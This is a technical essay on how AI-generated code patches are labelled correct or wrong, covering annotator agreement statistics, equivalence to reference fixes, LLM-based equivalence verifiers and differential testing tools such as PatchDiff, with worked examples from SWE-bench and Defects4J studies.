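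Two minutes can be enough to review a patch of a few lines. A developer can quickly see that a tool has deleted a statement where the reference fix adds a condition, and early repair tools produced many such patches. But two minutes is too short to trace the callers of a changed function or to find inputs on which two similar-looking versions behave differently. A hurried reviewer will probably judge a patch by its resemblance to the reference fix, and so accept wrong patches that look like it and reject correct ones that solve the problem differently.

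Le and colleagues checked whether the developers had answered arbitrarily. The developers spent longer on patches that received an "I don't know" and on patches they disagreed about. This is good evidence that they made an effort, but it doesn't show that they had enough time.

These labels are therefore better suited to detecting large differences than small ones. They can show that tool authors were roughly right, or that automatically generated tests missed most wrong patches, but not that a grader's false-pass rate is 3% rather than 6%, because a similar share of the labels may be wrong.

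### Kappa depends on how many patches are wrong

For two annotators, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of patches on which they agree. The term pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if each annotator kept their own proportion of "wrong" verdicts but distributed them at random. If one annotator calls a share *a* of the patches wrong and the other a share *b*, then pₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

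The same raw agreement can produce quite different kappas. For example, two annotators might judge 100 patches and disagree on ten, five in each direction.

| | Each calls 50 patches wrong | Each calls 90 patches wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "wrong" | 45 | 85 |
| Both answer "correct" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
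| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

On the scale that Le and colleagues used, 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement and 0.44 as only "moderate".

In real data, the question with higher raw agreement can have the lower kappa. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which measures whether coding agents follow a project's contribution rules, had two raters audit 150 of its checks. They agreed 98.0% of the time on one question, with a kappa of 0.72, and 96.7% of the time on another, with a kappa of 0.93. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 93% on the first question and about half on the second. In an extreme case, Bruno and colleagues reported 96.6% agreement on whether a bug report contains a summary but a kappa close to zero, because nearly every report contains one.

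Even when this effect lowers kappa, the low value still indicates that labels of the rarer kind are unreliable. In the right-hand column, each annotator calls ten patches correct, and the other agrees about only five of them. Researchers often cite the effect to explain away a low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), for example, attributes kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 between an AI judge and human annotators to the rarity of the violations they were looking for. Rarity is part of the explanation, but when violations are rare, a kappa around zero also means that the judge and the annotators hardly ever flagged the same one.

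Most patches from strong agents that have already passed a test suite are correct, so incorrect ones are rarer. This matters when evaluating a grader because its false-pass rate is calculated only from the incorrect patches.

### Root causes, symptoms and unrelated edits

More recent reviewers have worked on larger programs and asked harder questions. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their own repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 security bugs in C and C++ programs. They first checked automatically whether each patch stopped the original crash, passed the developers' tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing, in which a program mutates the crashing input to look for others that still cause a crash. Kumushi had 152 patches pass and Codex had 153, so these checks did not show which agent was better.

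People then examined all 305 patches to decide whether each one repaired the underlying defect (a root-cause fix) or only prevented the crash (a symptom fix), and whether it contained unrelated edits. For example, in the audio library libsndfile, a malformed file could declare a block size that didn't fit its number of channels, causing the decoder to write past the end of its memory. Codex added checks inside the decoding loop to stop those writes. Kumushi made the library reject such a file when it first reads the header. Both patches prevent the crash, but the study counts only Kumushi's as a root-cause fix.

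The raters were eight graduate students with experience in security research, and three of them judged each patch. They reproduced the crash and worked out its cause before giving a verdict, which they had to justify by referring to that cause. They worked separately and didn't know which agent had written which patch, a necessary precaution when the researchers have built one of the two agents. They could consult the developers' fix but didn't assume it was correct, since developers also sometimes fix only the symptom.

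A majority vote classified 57 of the 305 patches (19%) as symptom fixes. The rate was 15% for Kumushi's patches and 22% for Codex's. Whether a symptom fix is wrong depends on the standard. It is enough to resolve a bug report if the only requirement is to stop the crash, but it can leave the defect reachable by another route.

| Question | Agent | Share of "yes" ratings | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
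| Is it a root-cause fix? | Codex | 75% | 81% | 0.57 |
| | Kumushi | 83% | 86% | 0.62 |
| Does it contain unrelated edits? | Codex | 25% | 84% | 0.64 |
| | Kumushi | 32% | 74% | 0.47 |

The kappa here is Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters. Wang, Basque and colleagues attribute the modest values for root-cause fixes to the large share of "yes" ratings and not to real disagreement. But their figures suggest that raters did disagree about symptom fixes, the less common verdict. When one rater called a patch a root-cause fix, another agreed about nine times in ten, compared with only about six in ten for symptom fixes. This weakness matters because symptom fixes are what the automatic checks missed, and so are the main reason for the review.

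They attribute the lower agreement on Kumushi's unrelated edits to the subjectivity of deciding where a defect ends. Other studies found similar disagreement. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), two annotators looked for hallucinations by language models that repair programs. They reached a kappa of 0.82 on hallucinations in the repair itself, but 0.49 on hallucinations in the model's understanding of the bug. In *TerraProbe* (2026), three annotators reviewed 30 AI-assisted fixes to Terraform files, which describe cloud infrastructure. Their kappas were 0.75 to 0.81, and they disagreed mainly about whether a fix matched its intent. In the study by Shen and colleagues, coders judged whether defects reported by an AI reviewer lay outside the request in the issue, and their kappa was only 0.20 before they settled their differences. People seem to agree less about what a patch ought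 to do, or how far its job extends, than about what it does.

This kind of review also takes a lot of time. Wang, Basque and colleagues estimate about 16 minutes per patch, citing a 2014 study of people debugging with machine-generated patches. At that rate, three judgments on each of 305 patches would take 244 hours. The 35 developers in the Java study spent at most 35 hours in total.

### When annotators can see the grader's verdict

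*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave its annotators still more time. Its benchmark has 489 tasks in which an agent sets up a project, repairs it and writes the tests, either as separate tasks or all in one session. The results are graded by SWE-Judge, a language-model agent that reads and runs the submitted code. Three full-time annotators checked SWE-Judge on 946 submissions, taking about an hour on each, more than 25 times as long as the Java developers had for a patch.

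Of the 946 cases, 113 were separate patches and 489 were complete submissions that included a patch. The other 344 provide no patch labels, because the annotators judged only a project's setup or a set of tests.

For the separate tasks, the annotators received SWE-Judge's score and reasoning, the result from the conventional test script, and an additional analysis by a language model, then decided whether SWE-Judge or the test script was right. The annotators sided with SWE-Judge in 98.6% of the 371 cases where the two disagreed. For patches alone, they did so in 94.6% of 93 cases.

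SWE-Judge may deserve most of this. Still, the annotators saw an argument from one grader and only a verdict with a log from the other, and readers tend to accept the conclusion of a plausible argument they have just followed, an effect called anchoring. Labels made this way partly depend on the grader they are supposed to test. Guan and colleagues also drew a random sample of 86 cases in which the graders agreed, which avoided the separate problem of reviewing only disagreements. The annotators confirmed the verdict in 85 of those cases, though they could see it there as well.

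For the 489 complete submissions, the annotators gave their own scores from 0 to 2 on six aspects, and 99.1% of these scores were identical to SWE-Judge's. They matched it on 478 of 485 scores even for the quality of the code as read, which leaves more room for opinion than how a program behaves when run. Here they had to decide, for example, whether a fix was complete or had "obvious shortcomings". The security raters agreed with one another only 81% to 86% of the time on a question with two answers. Agreement with SWE-Judge so far above the usual agreement between people raises the suspicion that the annotators saw its scores before giving their own. They must have had its scores at some stage, because they also had to flag submissions that it had overrated or underrated.

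A second researcher rechecked 48 cases blind and found one discrepancy, though a sample of this size is compatible with a true discrepancy rate of up to about 11%.

There is a cheap precaution, which is to have annotators record a verdict before they see anybody else's.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Disagreement between annotators puts a lower limit on their error rate. If each patch has one true label, one of the two annotators must be wrong whenever they disagree, so two annotators who disagree on 10% of patches have an average error rate of at least 5%. When the security raters judged whether patches fixed the root cause, pairs of raters disagreed on an average of 19% of Codex's patches and 14% of Kumushi's. The average rater was therefore wrong on at least 9% of Codex's patches and 7% of Kumushi's, though a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual raters.

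High agreement does not show that the labels are correct, because annotators can all make the same mistake. Suppose a set contains 100 wrong patches, and 20 of them fail only on inputs that no reviewer thinks to try. If every reviewer catches the other 80 and accepts every correct patch, the reviewers never disagree. Kappa is then 1, even though they labeled a fifth of the wrong patches correct. The agent's patch to `split_bill` would be one of those 20 if all five reviewers checked it only with 100 cents. Reviewers who see the same reference fix, read the same test output and work under the same time limit are likely to overlook the same things.

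Some researchers compare each annotator's labels with a final reference label as well as with the other annotators' labels. *Trace2Eval* (2026) reports the two kinds of agreement separately, which shows who departs from the consensus. But its reference labels come from resolving disagreements among human annotators, so any mistake they all share remains.

Measuring annotators' accuracy requires patches whose status is known from something other than review, such as an input on which the patched program fails. An organiser can mix these patches into the annotators' list and count how many they wrongly accept. Le and colleagues came close to doing this unintentionally. Automatically generated tests showed that 51 of their patches behaved differently from the reference fix, and a majority of annotators had rejected every one, so the majority's miss rate on patches like these is probably below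 6%. These patches may be easier to judge than other incorrect ones, though, because a test generator could find the difference. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code that their participants reviewed, but told participants that nobody would score whether they found the faults.

A count of misses should also distinguish between a reviewer who overlooks a defect and one who sees it but decides it doesn't matter. AI reviewers often dismiss defects they have noticed. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. If human annotators do the same, giving them more time won't help, because they have a different idea of what the patch had to achieve. An organiser can tell the two kinds of miss apart only if annotators write down their reasons, which Le and colleagues made optional and Wang,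 Basque and colleagues required.

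## Judging whether a patch is equivalent to the reference fix

Le and colleagues asked the developers in their study whether each patch was semantically equivalent to the reference fix. That question has no definite answer until someone specifies which inputs are permitted and which behaviour to compare, because changing either choice can change a patch's label.

### Choosing the inputs and the behaviour

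Suppose the developers' repair of `split_bill` looks like this:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share, left = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)
```

An agent submits a version that deals out the cents one by one, like cards:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    if people < 1:
        raise ValueError("need at least one person")
    shares = [0] * people
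    for cent in range(total):
        shares[cent % people] += 1
    return shares
```

| Permitted inputs | Behaviour compared | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Bills of zero cents or more, at least one person | Return value | Yes |
| The same, plus refunds (negative totals) | Return value | No: −100 cents for three gives `[-33, -33, -34]` and `[0, 0, 0]` |
| Bills of zero cents or more, zero people allowed | Return value, and whether an exception occurs | Yes |
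| The same | Return value, and the type of exception | No: `ZeroDivisionError` and `ValueError` |
| Bills of zero cents or more, at least one person | Return value within one second | No: the agent's loop takes far longer on a bill of a billion cents |

Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, put these choices into a formal definition. A comparison needs a set *D* of permitted inputs, a list *O* of the behaviours to observe, assumptions about everything outside the program (libraries, files, the clock), and a rule for runs that take too long. Under those assumptions, programs *P* and *Q* are equivalent if

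*O*(*P*(*x*)) = *O*(*Q*(*x*)) for every *x* in *D*.

The list *O* can include return values, exceptions, changes to objects that the caller can see, effects on the outside world, and whether the program finishes. Each item needs its own test of sameness. Two decimal numbers might count as equal if they differ by less than a billionth, and two lists if they hold the same items in any order. Kachroo and colleagues insist on settling all this before the comparison, because otherwise an evaluator could dismiss any difference by declaring the input out of scope.

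Developers seldom document a project's permitted inputs. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give the example of a year field declared as an integer. The developers may assume that the year is always positive, and anyone comparing two patches has to guess whether they do.

### What equivalence proves

The requirements allow a set of behaviours, *S*(*x*), on each input *x*. A patch is correct if its behaviour lies in *S*(*x*) for every permitted *x*. A patch that always behaves like a correct reference fix is therefore also correct. But a correct patch may behave differently from the reference fix, because *S*(*x*) may contain several behaviours and the reference fix has only one of them. For example, the `[35, 33, 33]` patch differs from the reference fix and still does everything the user requested.

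| | Patch is equivalent | Patch behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fix is correct | Correct | Could be correct or wrong |
| Reference fix is wrong or incomplete | Wrong | Could be correct or wrong |

The conclusion in the upper left cell holds only if the comparison covers everything the requirements cover. The card-dealing patch returns the right shares, so it would pass a comparison of return values, but it would be too slow for a service that has to answer within a second.

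In the lower left cell, the reference fix is wrong, so a patch equivalent to it is wrong too. If the library's developers had written the repair that hands out only one leftover cent, an identical patch from an agent would be equivalent to the reference fix and still lose a cent on a bill of 101. An annotator who knows only that the two match can't tell which of the left-hand cells the patch belongs in, so equivalence doesn't show that a patch is correct until somebody has checked the reference fix.

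Wang, Xu and He found defective reference fixes for 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 6% of the total. An older study of Java patches by Ye, Martinez and Monperrus also encountered flawed reference fixes. According to Wu and colleagues, automatically generated tests exposed differences from the reference fix in 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong. The other six differences were false alarms, whose causes included inputs that the program was never meant to receive and imperfections in the reference fixes.

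### Why no procedure can decide every case

Equivalence is undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every pair of programs. The proof fits in a few lines:

```python
def reference(n):
    return 0

def patch(n):
    any_program()     # no visible effects; result ignored
    return 0
```

The two functions are equivalent if and only if `any_program` eventually finishes. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of functions could therefore decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

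Many individual pairs are still easy to settle. A single permitted input on which two programs differ proves that they aren't equivalent. Two patches that differ only in spacing and comments are normally equivalent. When there are finitely many permitted inputs and every run ends, a computer can try them all. If `split_bill` only had to handle bills of up to 10,000 cents and groups of up to 20 people, there would be 200,020 combinations, and checking every one would settle whether two patches are equivalent on that range.

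Tools can also prove equivalence for restricted languages and restricted kinds of change. Kachroo and colleagues mention translation validation, which checks a particular compiler output against its input code, and Alive2, which checks the rewriting steps of the LLVM compiler. Such tools need an exact model of everything the code can do, and nobody has a complete model of the libraries, settings and databases that a Django patch uses.

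Comparing real patches can often prove that they differ but rarely that they are equivalent. This is a good reason to allow a third verdict, as Kachroo and colleagues do with "unclear", instead of treating patches as equivalent whenever no difference is found.

### Rules that repair researchers use

Without proofs, researchers have mostly compared patches by eye. Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, observed that the usual criterion, semantic similarity to the developers' patch, had no explicit definition. They tried to derive one by examining patches that the makers of six Java repair tools had labelled correct and identifying which differences from the developers' patches the toolmakers had accepted. The paper lists ten rules, five of which are in the table. The table's last column isn't part of the rules.

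| Rule | Developers' fix | Tool's patch | Do they behave alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerating | `fa * fb > 0.0` | `fa * fb >= 0.0 && !(fa * fb == 0.0)` | Always |
| Unrolling a method | Calls a method that checks whether a rate lies between 0 and 1 | Writes the same checks out in place | Yes, unless a subclass replaces the method |
| New object instead of a default value | `str = ""` | `str = new String()` | Yes, unless other code asks whether two strings are the same object |
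| Same exception, different message | Message quotes the invalid text | No message | Only if messages don't count |
| More null checks | Skips an entry if either of two strings is missing | Also skips it in two further cases | Depends on the surrounding code |

The rule on messages reflects a choice about which behaviours to observe, and other evaluators choose differently. The hidden test for scikit-learn-14520 requires the exact wording of a warning, so a patch would fail it over the kind of difference this rule allows. The rule on null checks is even looser. The edits it covers are often harmless, but an annotator who applies it without reading the surrounding code could accept a patch that skips too much.

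The rules come from toolmakers' labels, so they may also preserve the kind of mistakes that the developers caught in the study by Le and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues then ran 16 repair tools on the 395 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and labelled a plausible patch correct only if it was identical to the developers' patch or fell under one of the rules. Their counts for all the tools add up to 641 plausible repairs, of which 143 (22%) received the label. They deliberately avoid calling the other 78% incorrect, because their rules miss some equivalent patches, and they add that the developers' patch may itself be faulty. Anyone who reuses such labels to test a grader should treat the unmatched patches as unlabelled.

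### How often correct patches differ from the reference

In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) collected patches that ten repair tools had produced for Defects4J. Wu and colleagues cite the study's finding that, of 177 patches judged correct, 45 differed from the developers' patches.

| Compared with the developers' patch | Patches |
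|---|---|
| Identical | 132 |
| Different edit in the same place | 33 |
| Same edit in a different place | 2 |
| Different edit in a different place | 10 |

Some of the 45 patches look nothing like the developers' fixes. For one bug in a charting library, the developers reset two values while copying an object, whereas a tool called SimFix recalculated them in another method 430 lines away. In another case, the developers deleted a few lines, while SimFix put them under a condition that can never be true.

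A grader that compared the text of patches would have rejected all 45, a quarter of the sample. The study can't show how many correct patches a comparison of behaviour would reject, because its patches had been screened largely for equivalence. The toolmakers had already labelled every patch correct, usually because they considered it equivalent to the developers' patch. Wang, Wen and colleagues then had 27 third-year undergraduates recheck most of the patches, with three students per patch, and asked them about equivalence again. A patch like `[35, 33, 33]`, which is arguably correct but behaves differently, had little chance of getting through.

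At least one of the 45 isn't strictly equivalent either. Math-53 is a bug in a method that adds two complex numbers. The method raises an exception if the second number is missing, and the developers added a line after that check that returns "not a number" if either number is invalid. The tool CapGen inserted the same line before the check. If the first number is invalid and the second is missing, the developers' version raises the exception while CapGen's returns "not a number", although Wang, Wen and colleagues concluded that the order makes no difference. The method declares this exception in its first line, so a missing number is arguably a permitted input with a specified result.

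When Yu and colleagues wrote their stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, they inspected all 500 tasks and, according to Wu and colleagues, found 53 in which a new test required something specific to the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests. The figure counts tasks, not patches, but it suggests that in about one task in ten, the reference fix does something that a correct patch doesn't have to do.

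*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has 212 tasks in which an agent changes a machine-learning system, for example by adding a check on incoming data. A generation pipeline wrote both the tasks and the reference solutions, so no project merged these references, and the researchers describe each as one valid implementation among others. To find out whether the tests accept other correct solutions, they had five annotators examine ten agent patches. Two annotators judged each patch separately, with access to the task, tests, reference solution and repository. Both called the patch a correct alternative in eight cases. They disagreed about the other two, and a third annotator accepted both patches.

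All ten patches were judged correct, but a sample this small is compatible with up to about 30% of such patches being wrong. Tran and colleagues also don't state how they chose the ten or whether all of them had passed the tests. If they all had, the audit shows that passing patches can be correct without copying the reference, but not that the tests accept every correct alternative. Checking that would require looking for correct patches among those that failed. The annotators also initially disagreed about two of the ten patches, even with the reference solution in front of them.

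### Asking a language model

A language model can read far more code than a hurried annotator. Ugare and Chandra tested whether one can judge if two patches are equivalent without running the project's code or tests. Their verifier, an agent, receives both patches, the hidden tests and the repository. It can search and read files for up to 100 steps, and it can run small scripts only to check how Python itself behaves.

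When they let the agent reason freely, it tended to assume things it hadn't checked. They therefore gave it a form to complete:

1. State what each patch changes and what the fail-to-pass tests check.
2. For each test, trace the code that runs with the first patch and predict whether the test passes. Do the same for the second patch.
3. Compare the two predictions.
4. If any pair differs, name the test and the code responsible.
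5. Conclude that the patches are equivalent only if every pair matches.

The Django task django-13670 shows how the form helps. Both patches were supposed to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000. One used `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other used `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. Without the form, the agent decided that both print "76" for the year 476. With the form, the agent looked up `format` and found that the patched file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number.

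Ugare and Chandra measured accuracy on two sets. For the harder one, they paired up patches that different agents had written for the same bug, and favoured pairs that look alike although only one passes the tests. The other compares 200 patches from one agent with the reference fix, half of them passing and half failing. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model:

| Method | 170 difficult pairs | 200 patches against the reference fix |
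|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the text, best cut-off | not measured | 73% |
| One call to the model, patches and issue only | not measured | 86.0% |
| Agent reasoning freely | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| Agent completing the form | 88.8% | 93.0% |

The form nearly tripled the number of steps on the difficult pairs. It helped most with equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On non-equivalent pairs, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the verifier still labeled about one in six of them equivalent. For the 200 patches, Ugare and Chandra report only the overall accuracy, which implies 14 mistakes, so the verifier wrongly accepted between 0 and 14 of the 100 failing patches.

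Overall accuracy can hide a large gap between a model's accuracy on equivalent pairs and on non-equivalent ones. In *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark of original and modified programs, the small model GPT-4.1-nano correctly classified 99.33% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones, because it almost always answered "no".

The labels behind the 93% also limit what it shows. Ugare and Chandra used "equivalence modulo tests", which counts two patches as equivalent if they get the same result on every test in the benchmark's suite. They didn't establish whether the patches were truly equivalent. As with the labels in SWEPatchTest, a verifier is therefore marked wrong when it notices an error that the tests miss. The 93% measures how well the model predicts the results of tests it was allowed to read, and a verifier that scored 100% would reproduce every mistake in the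 test-based labels. That may be acceptable if the aim is to avoid running the tests, but it makes the verifier unsuitable as an independent source of labels.

Kachroo and colleagues checked their own system, FEAgent, against direct execution instead. FEAgent maps how the parts of each program connect and uses the map to propose inputs on which the two programs might differ. Two copies of a model, each given only one of the programs, then predict what happens on each input. This separation prevents either copy from adjusting its prediction to match the other's. Fixed rules compare the predictions and return "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear".

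FEAgent checked 331 agent patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It flagged 109 as different from the reference fix, and execution confirmed a difference in 94, or 28.4% of all 331. All 331 would count as equivalent to their reference fixes under equivalence modulo tests. The 94 patches aren't necessarily wrong, since a patch may differ in ways the issue permits. The true number of differing patches may also be higher, because execution was used to check only the patches FEAgent flagged.

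Even labels made specifically for equivalence contain errors. FEAgent also disputed 230 of the 1,200 labels in EquiBench, a collection of short program pairs, and execution supported it in 216 of those cases. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) examined a model's apparent mistakes and found four in which the model had correctly identified a difference between programs labeled equivalent.

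## Running the patch and the reference fix on new tests

In differential testing, a tool runs both versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences in behaviour, whereas an annotator who reads the two patches has to work out what each one does. Anyone can then rerun an input that exposed a difference. But the tool can miss differences, and some of the ones it finds don't matter.

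### How PatchDiff searches for a difference

Most patches change a few lines of a large project, and a test that never reaches those lines gives the same result on both versions. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to aim tests at the changed code. It works in five steps:

1. PatchDiff skips any patch whose code is identical to the reference fix apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's own tests on both versions and records every chain of calls that leads from a test to a function that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that isn't test code becomes a target function.
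3. It selects up to ten target functions, preferring those only a few calls away from the changed code. For each one, it shows GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, both patches, the relevant code and example chains of calls. The model has to reason about how the patches affect the target function, then write a test file that passes on one version and fails on the other. PatchDiff requests ten files per function.
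4. If a file doesn't separate the versions and some of its tests fail on both, the model sees the results from the reference version and rewrites the tests to pass there. It gets two attempts.
5. PatchDiff discards tests that enter the program through anything other than a target function. It runs the remaining tests 20 times on each version, and keeps a test only if one version passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least one.

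The developers' own tests call the target functions directly, so the developers presumably care what those functions do. A difference inside a helper function might never affect anybody. The drawback is that PatchDiff can't examine a function that no existing test calls.

The SymPy patch that skips the check for imaginary coordinates shows why running the code helps. SymPy's `im` function returns the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it returns something Python treats as true even when the imaginary part is zero, so SymPy rejected points with real coordinates. The developers' fix checks `im(a).is_zero` for each coordinate `a` and raises the error only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch puts the faulty check, unchanged, under the condition `if evaluate:`.

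A reader has to look up `im` and `is_zero` to see what is wrong with CodeStory's patch. PatchDiff's test just calls `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. The developers' version raises the error, while CodeStory's creates the point. The old code also rejected this point, and the user had complained only about points without imaginary coordinates, so the patch broke something that used to work.

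PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version because some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code. Suppose a test fails at random with probability *p* on either version. It passes all 20 runs on a given version with probability *q* = (1 − *p*)²⁰. PatchDiff keeps the test if exactly one version passes all 20 runs, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). It almost never keeps a test that fails half the time, but it has a 50% chance of keeping one that fails in 3.4% of runs. Such a test must first give different results on the two versions in an initial run, which happens about 7% of the time, but PatchDiff can generate 100 test files for a single patch. Keeping only tests that fail all 20 runs on the other version would remove nearly all of these false differences, but it would also discard tests that expose real, intermittent faults.

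### What PatchDiff found in 877 passing patches

The 7.8% of passing patches that failed the projects' complete test suites were 68 out of 877. (Wang and colleagues ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as spaces at the end of a line.) They then ran PatchDiff on the same 877 patches, which came from three agents. Wu and colleagues worked out how the two checks overlap:

| | PatchDiff finds a difference | No difference found | Total |
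|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the full test suite | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| Passes the full test suite | 215 | 594 | 809 |
| Total | 260 | 617 | 877 |

The top row gives a rough idea of how much PatchDiff misses. The developers' tests show that all 68 patches in that row are wrong, and PatchDiff found no difference in 23 of them, or about a third. It may miss a larger share of other faults, because it starts from existing tests, and an existing test can reach each of the faults in these 68 patches.

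Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose projects used a recent enough version of Python. Neither found a difference in any patch, whereas PatchDiff found differences in 56. This is weaker evidence for PatchDiff than it looks, because Pynguin produced tests for only three patches and CoverUp for only 40. CoverUp failed partly because it couldn't set up the databases that Django needs.

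### Why a difference is not yet an error

PatchDiff's model writes tests to expose any difference between two patches, even one the user who filed the issue wouldn't care about. In step 4, the model also rewrites tests so that the reference fix passes them. A person still has to decide whether the patch or the test is wrong.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. One researcher judged each patch against the issue, the repository, the reference fix and the test results, and consulted a second researcher when unsure.

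| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 11 broke unrelated behaviour, 6 fixed only some cases, 3 made harmful changes that the fix didn't need, 2 contained plain coding errors |
| Correct | 4 | In 2 cases the reference fix had changed something irrelevant to the issue, and in 2 the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour |
| Uncertain | 51 | The issue doesn't settle which behaviour is right |

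An issue from matplotlib, a plotting library, is typical of the uncertain cases. A user couldn't save a figure with pickle, Python's format for storing objects, because the figure contained a canvas object that pickle can't store. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas when saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is a common way to handle such objects. The developers' fix makes the canvas available again after loading. The issue doesn't require either behaviour. Two thirds of the sample ended up uncertain, although every task came from a benchmark that annotators had screened for clear issues.

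Half of the 22 wrong patches had also failed the developers' full test suite. Only PatchDiff had flagged 66 of the patches in the sample, and 11 of those, or one in six, were definitely wrong. At that rate, about 36 of all 215 such patches are wrong. If PatchDiff misses a third of the wrong patches that pass the full suite, roughly another 18 are among the 594 patches that neither check flagged. These estimates are rough because they come from 11 cases and count every uncertain patch as correct.

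The choice of label greatly affects the agents' scores. If every patch that behaves differently from the reference fix counted as wrong, the three agents' scores would fall by 17.3 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues estimate that wrong patches inflate the scores by only about 6 points. They get this figure by extending the result for the 77 patches to all 260 and adding the 23 wrong patches that PatchDiff missed, again counting the uncertain ones as correct.

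In 21 of the 77 patches inspected, the difference came from something the agent had changed and the developers had not. Only four differed because the agent had left out a change that the developers made. Faulty additions accounted for eight of the 22 wrong patches, so a reviewer who checks only whether a patch contains everything in the reference fix will overlook them.

### Results on older Java patches

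Program repair researchers were using differential testing on Java programs before language models wrote patches. The tool DiffTGen directs a test generator, EvoSuite, at the code where two versions differ, then compares the two versions' outputs. Randoop, a general-purpose test generator, builds random sequences of method calls and records what the program returns. When Randoop runs on the reference version, the recorded results become the expected results for the patched version.

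Le and colleagues ran DiffTGen and Randoop on the 189 patches that their 35 developers had judged. DiffTGen could make up to 30 one-minute searches, and Randoop 30 runs of up to five minutes each. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus later tested 638 Java patches that other researchers had already labelled. Wu and colleagues report their results, along with those from DiffTGen's original evaluation.

| Tests | Patches examined | Patches flagged |
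|---|---|---|
| DiffTGen, original evaluation | 79 that might be wrong | 39 (49%) |
| DiffTGen, Le and colleagues | 152 wrong by majority vote | 27 (18%) |
| Randoop, Le and colleagues | the same 152 | 31 (20%) |
| Both tools, Le and colleagues | the same 152 | 51 (34%) |
| DiffTGen, Ye and colleagues | 381 labelled wrong | 143 (38%) |
| Random testing, Ye and colleagues | the same 381 | 274 (72%) |
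| Random testing, Ye and colleagues | 257 labelled correct | 16 (6%) |

DiffTGen and Randoop mostly found different faults, and both flagged only seven of the same patches. Le and colleagues summarise their result by saying that the tools identified fewer than a fifth of the wrong patches, which is true of DiffTGen alone but not of the two tools together.

The patches, labels and time limits behind the 34% and the 72% were different, so the two figures don't show that test generators had become twice as good. DiffTGen's rate alone was 18% on one set of wrong patches and 38% on the other. Even when DiffTGen and the tests of Ye and colleagues were run on the same 381 patches, the conditions differed. Ye and colleagues gave EvoSuite 100 seconds for their tests and 60 for DiffTGen, and the two methods handled crashes differently. In two cases from another part of the study, the program ran out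 of memory before DiffTGen had recorded any values to compare, while the other method could count the crash itself as a difference.

The low detection rates matter most when researchers label every surviving patch correct, as some early repair studies did. In the set used by Le and colleagues, 138 patches survived both tools, but a majority of developers had judged 101 of them wrong. Labels made this way agreed poorly with the developers' majority labels, with a kappa of only 0.146.

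The generated tests are more useful for finding mistakes in existing labels. Ye and colleagues found ten wrong labels by rechecking only the 16 flagged patches out of 257; the other six were false alarms. Le and colleagues found four patches that the tests showed to be different from the reference fix, although the makers of the repair tools had called one of them correct and had been unable to decide about the other three. Most of the developers had rejected all four. Developers spent about as long on the 51 flagged patches as on the rest, so these mistakes weren't confined to patches that took a long time to judge. However, this kind of check can't find correct patches that were labelled "wrong", because it can only change a label from "correct" to "wrong".

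Some tests avoid relying on the reference fix by looking only for behaviour that would be a fault in almost any program. Opad, one such tool described by Wu and colleagues, looks for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 patches labelled wrong. It can't detect a wrong answer, so a patch to `split_bill` that loses a cent without crashing would pass. It can also reject a valid patch, as it did in one case where the patch triggered an unrelated defect already in the program.

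### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a test generator draws inputs at random, and a share *p* of the inputs it can draw exposes the fault. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 0.5% of inputs expose the fault, 200 tests miss it with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes 598 tests.

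| Share of inputs that expose the fault | Missed by 200 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.01% | practically never | practically never |
| 0.5% | 37% | 0.7% | practically never |
| 0.05% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |

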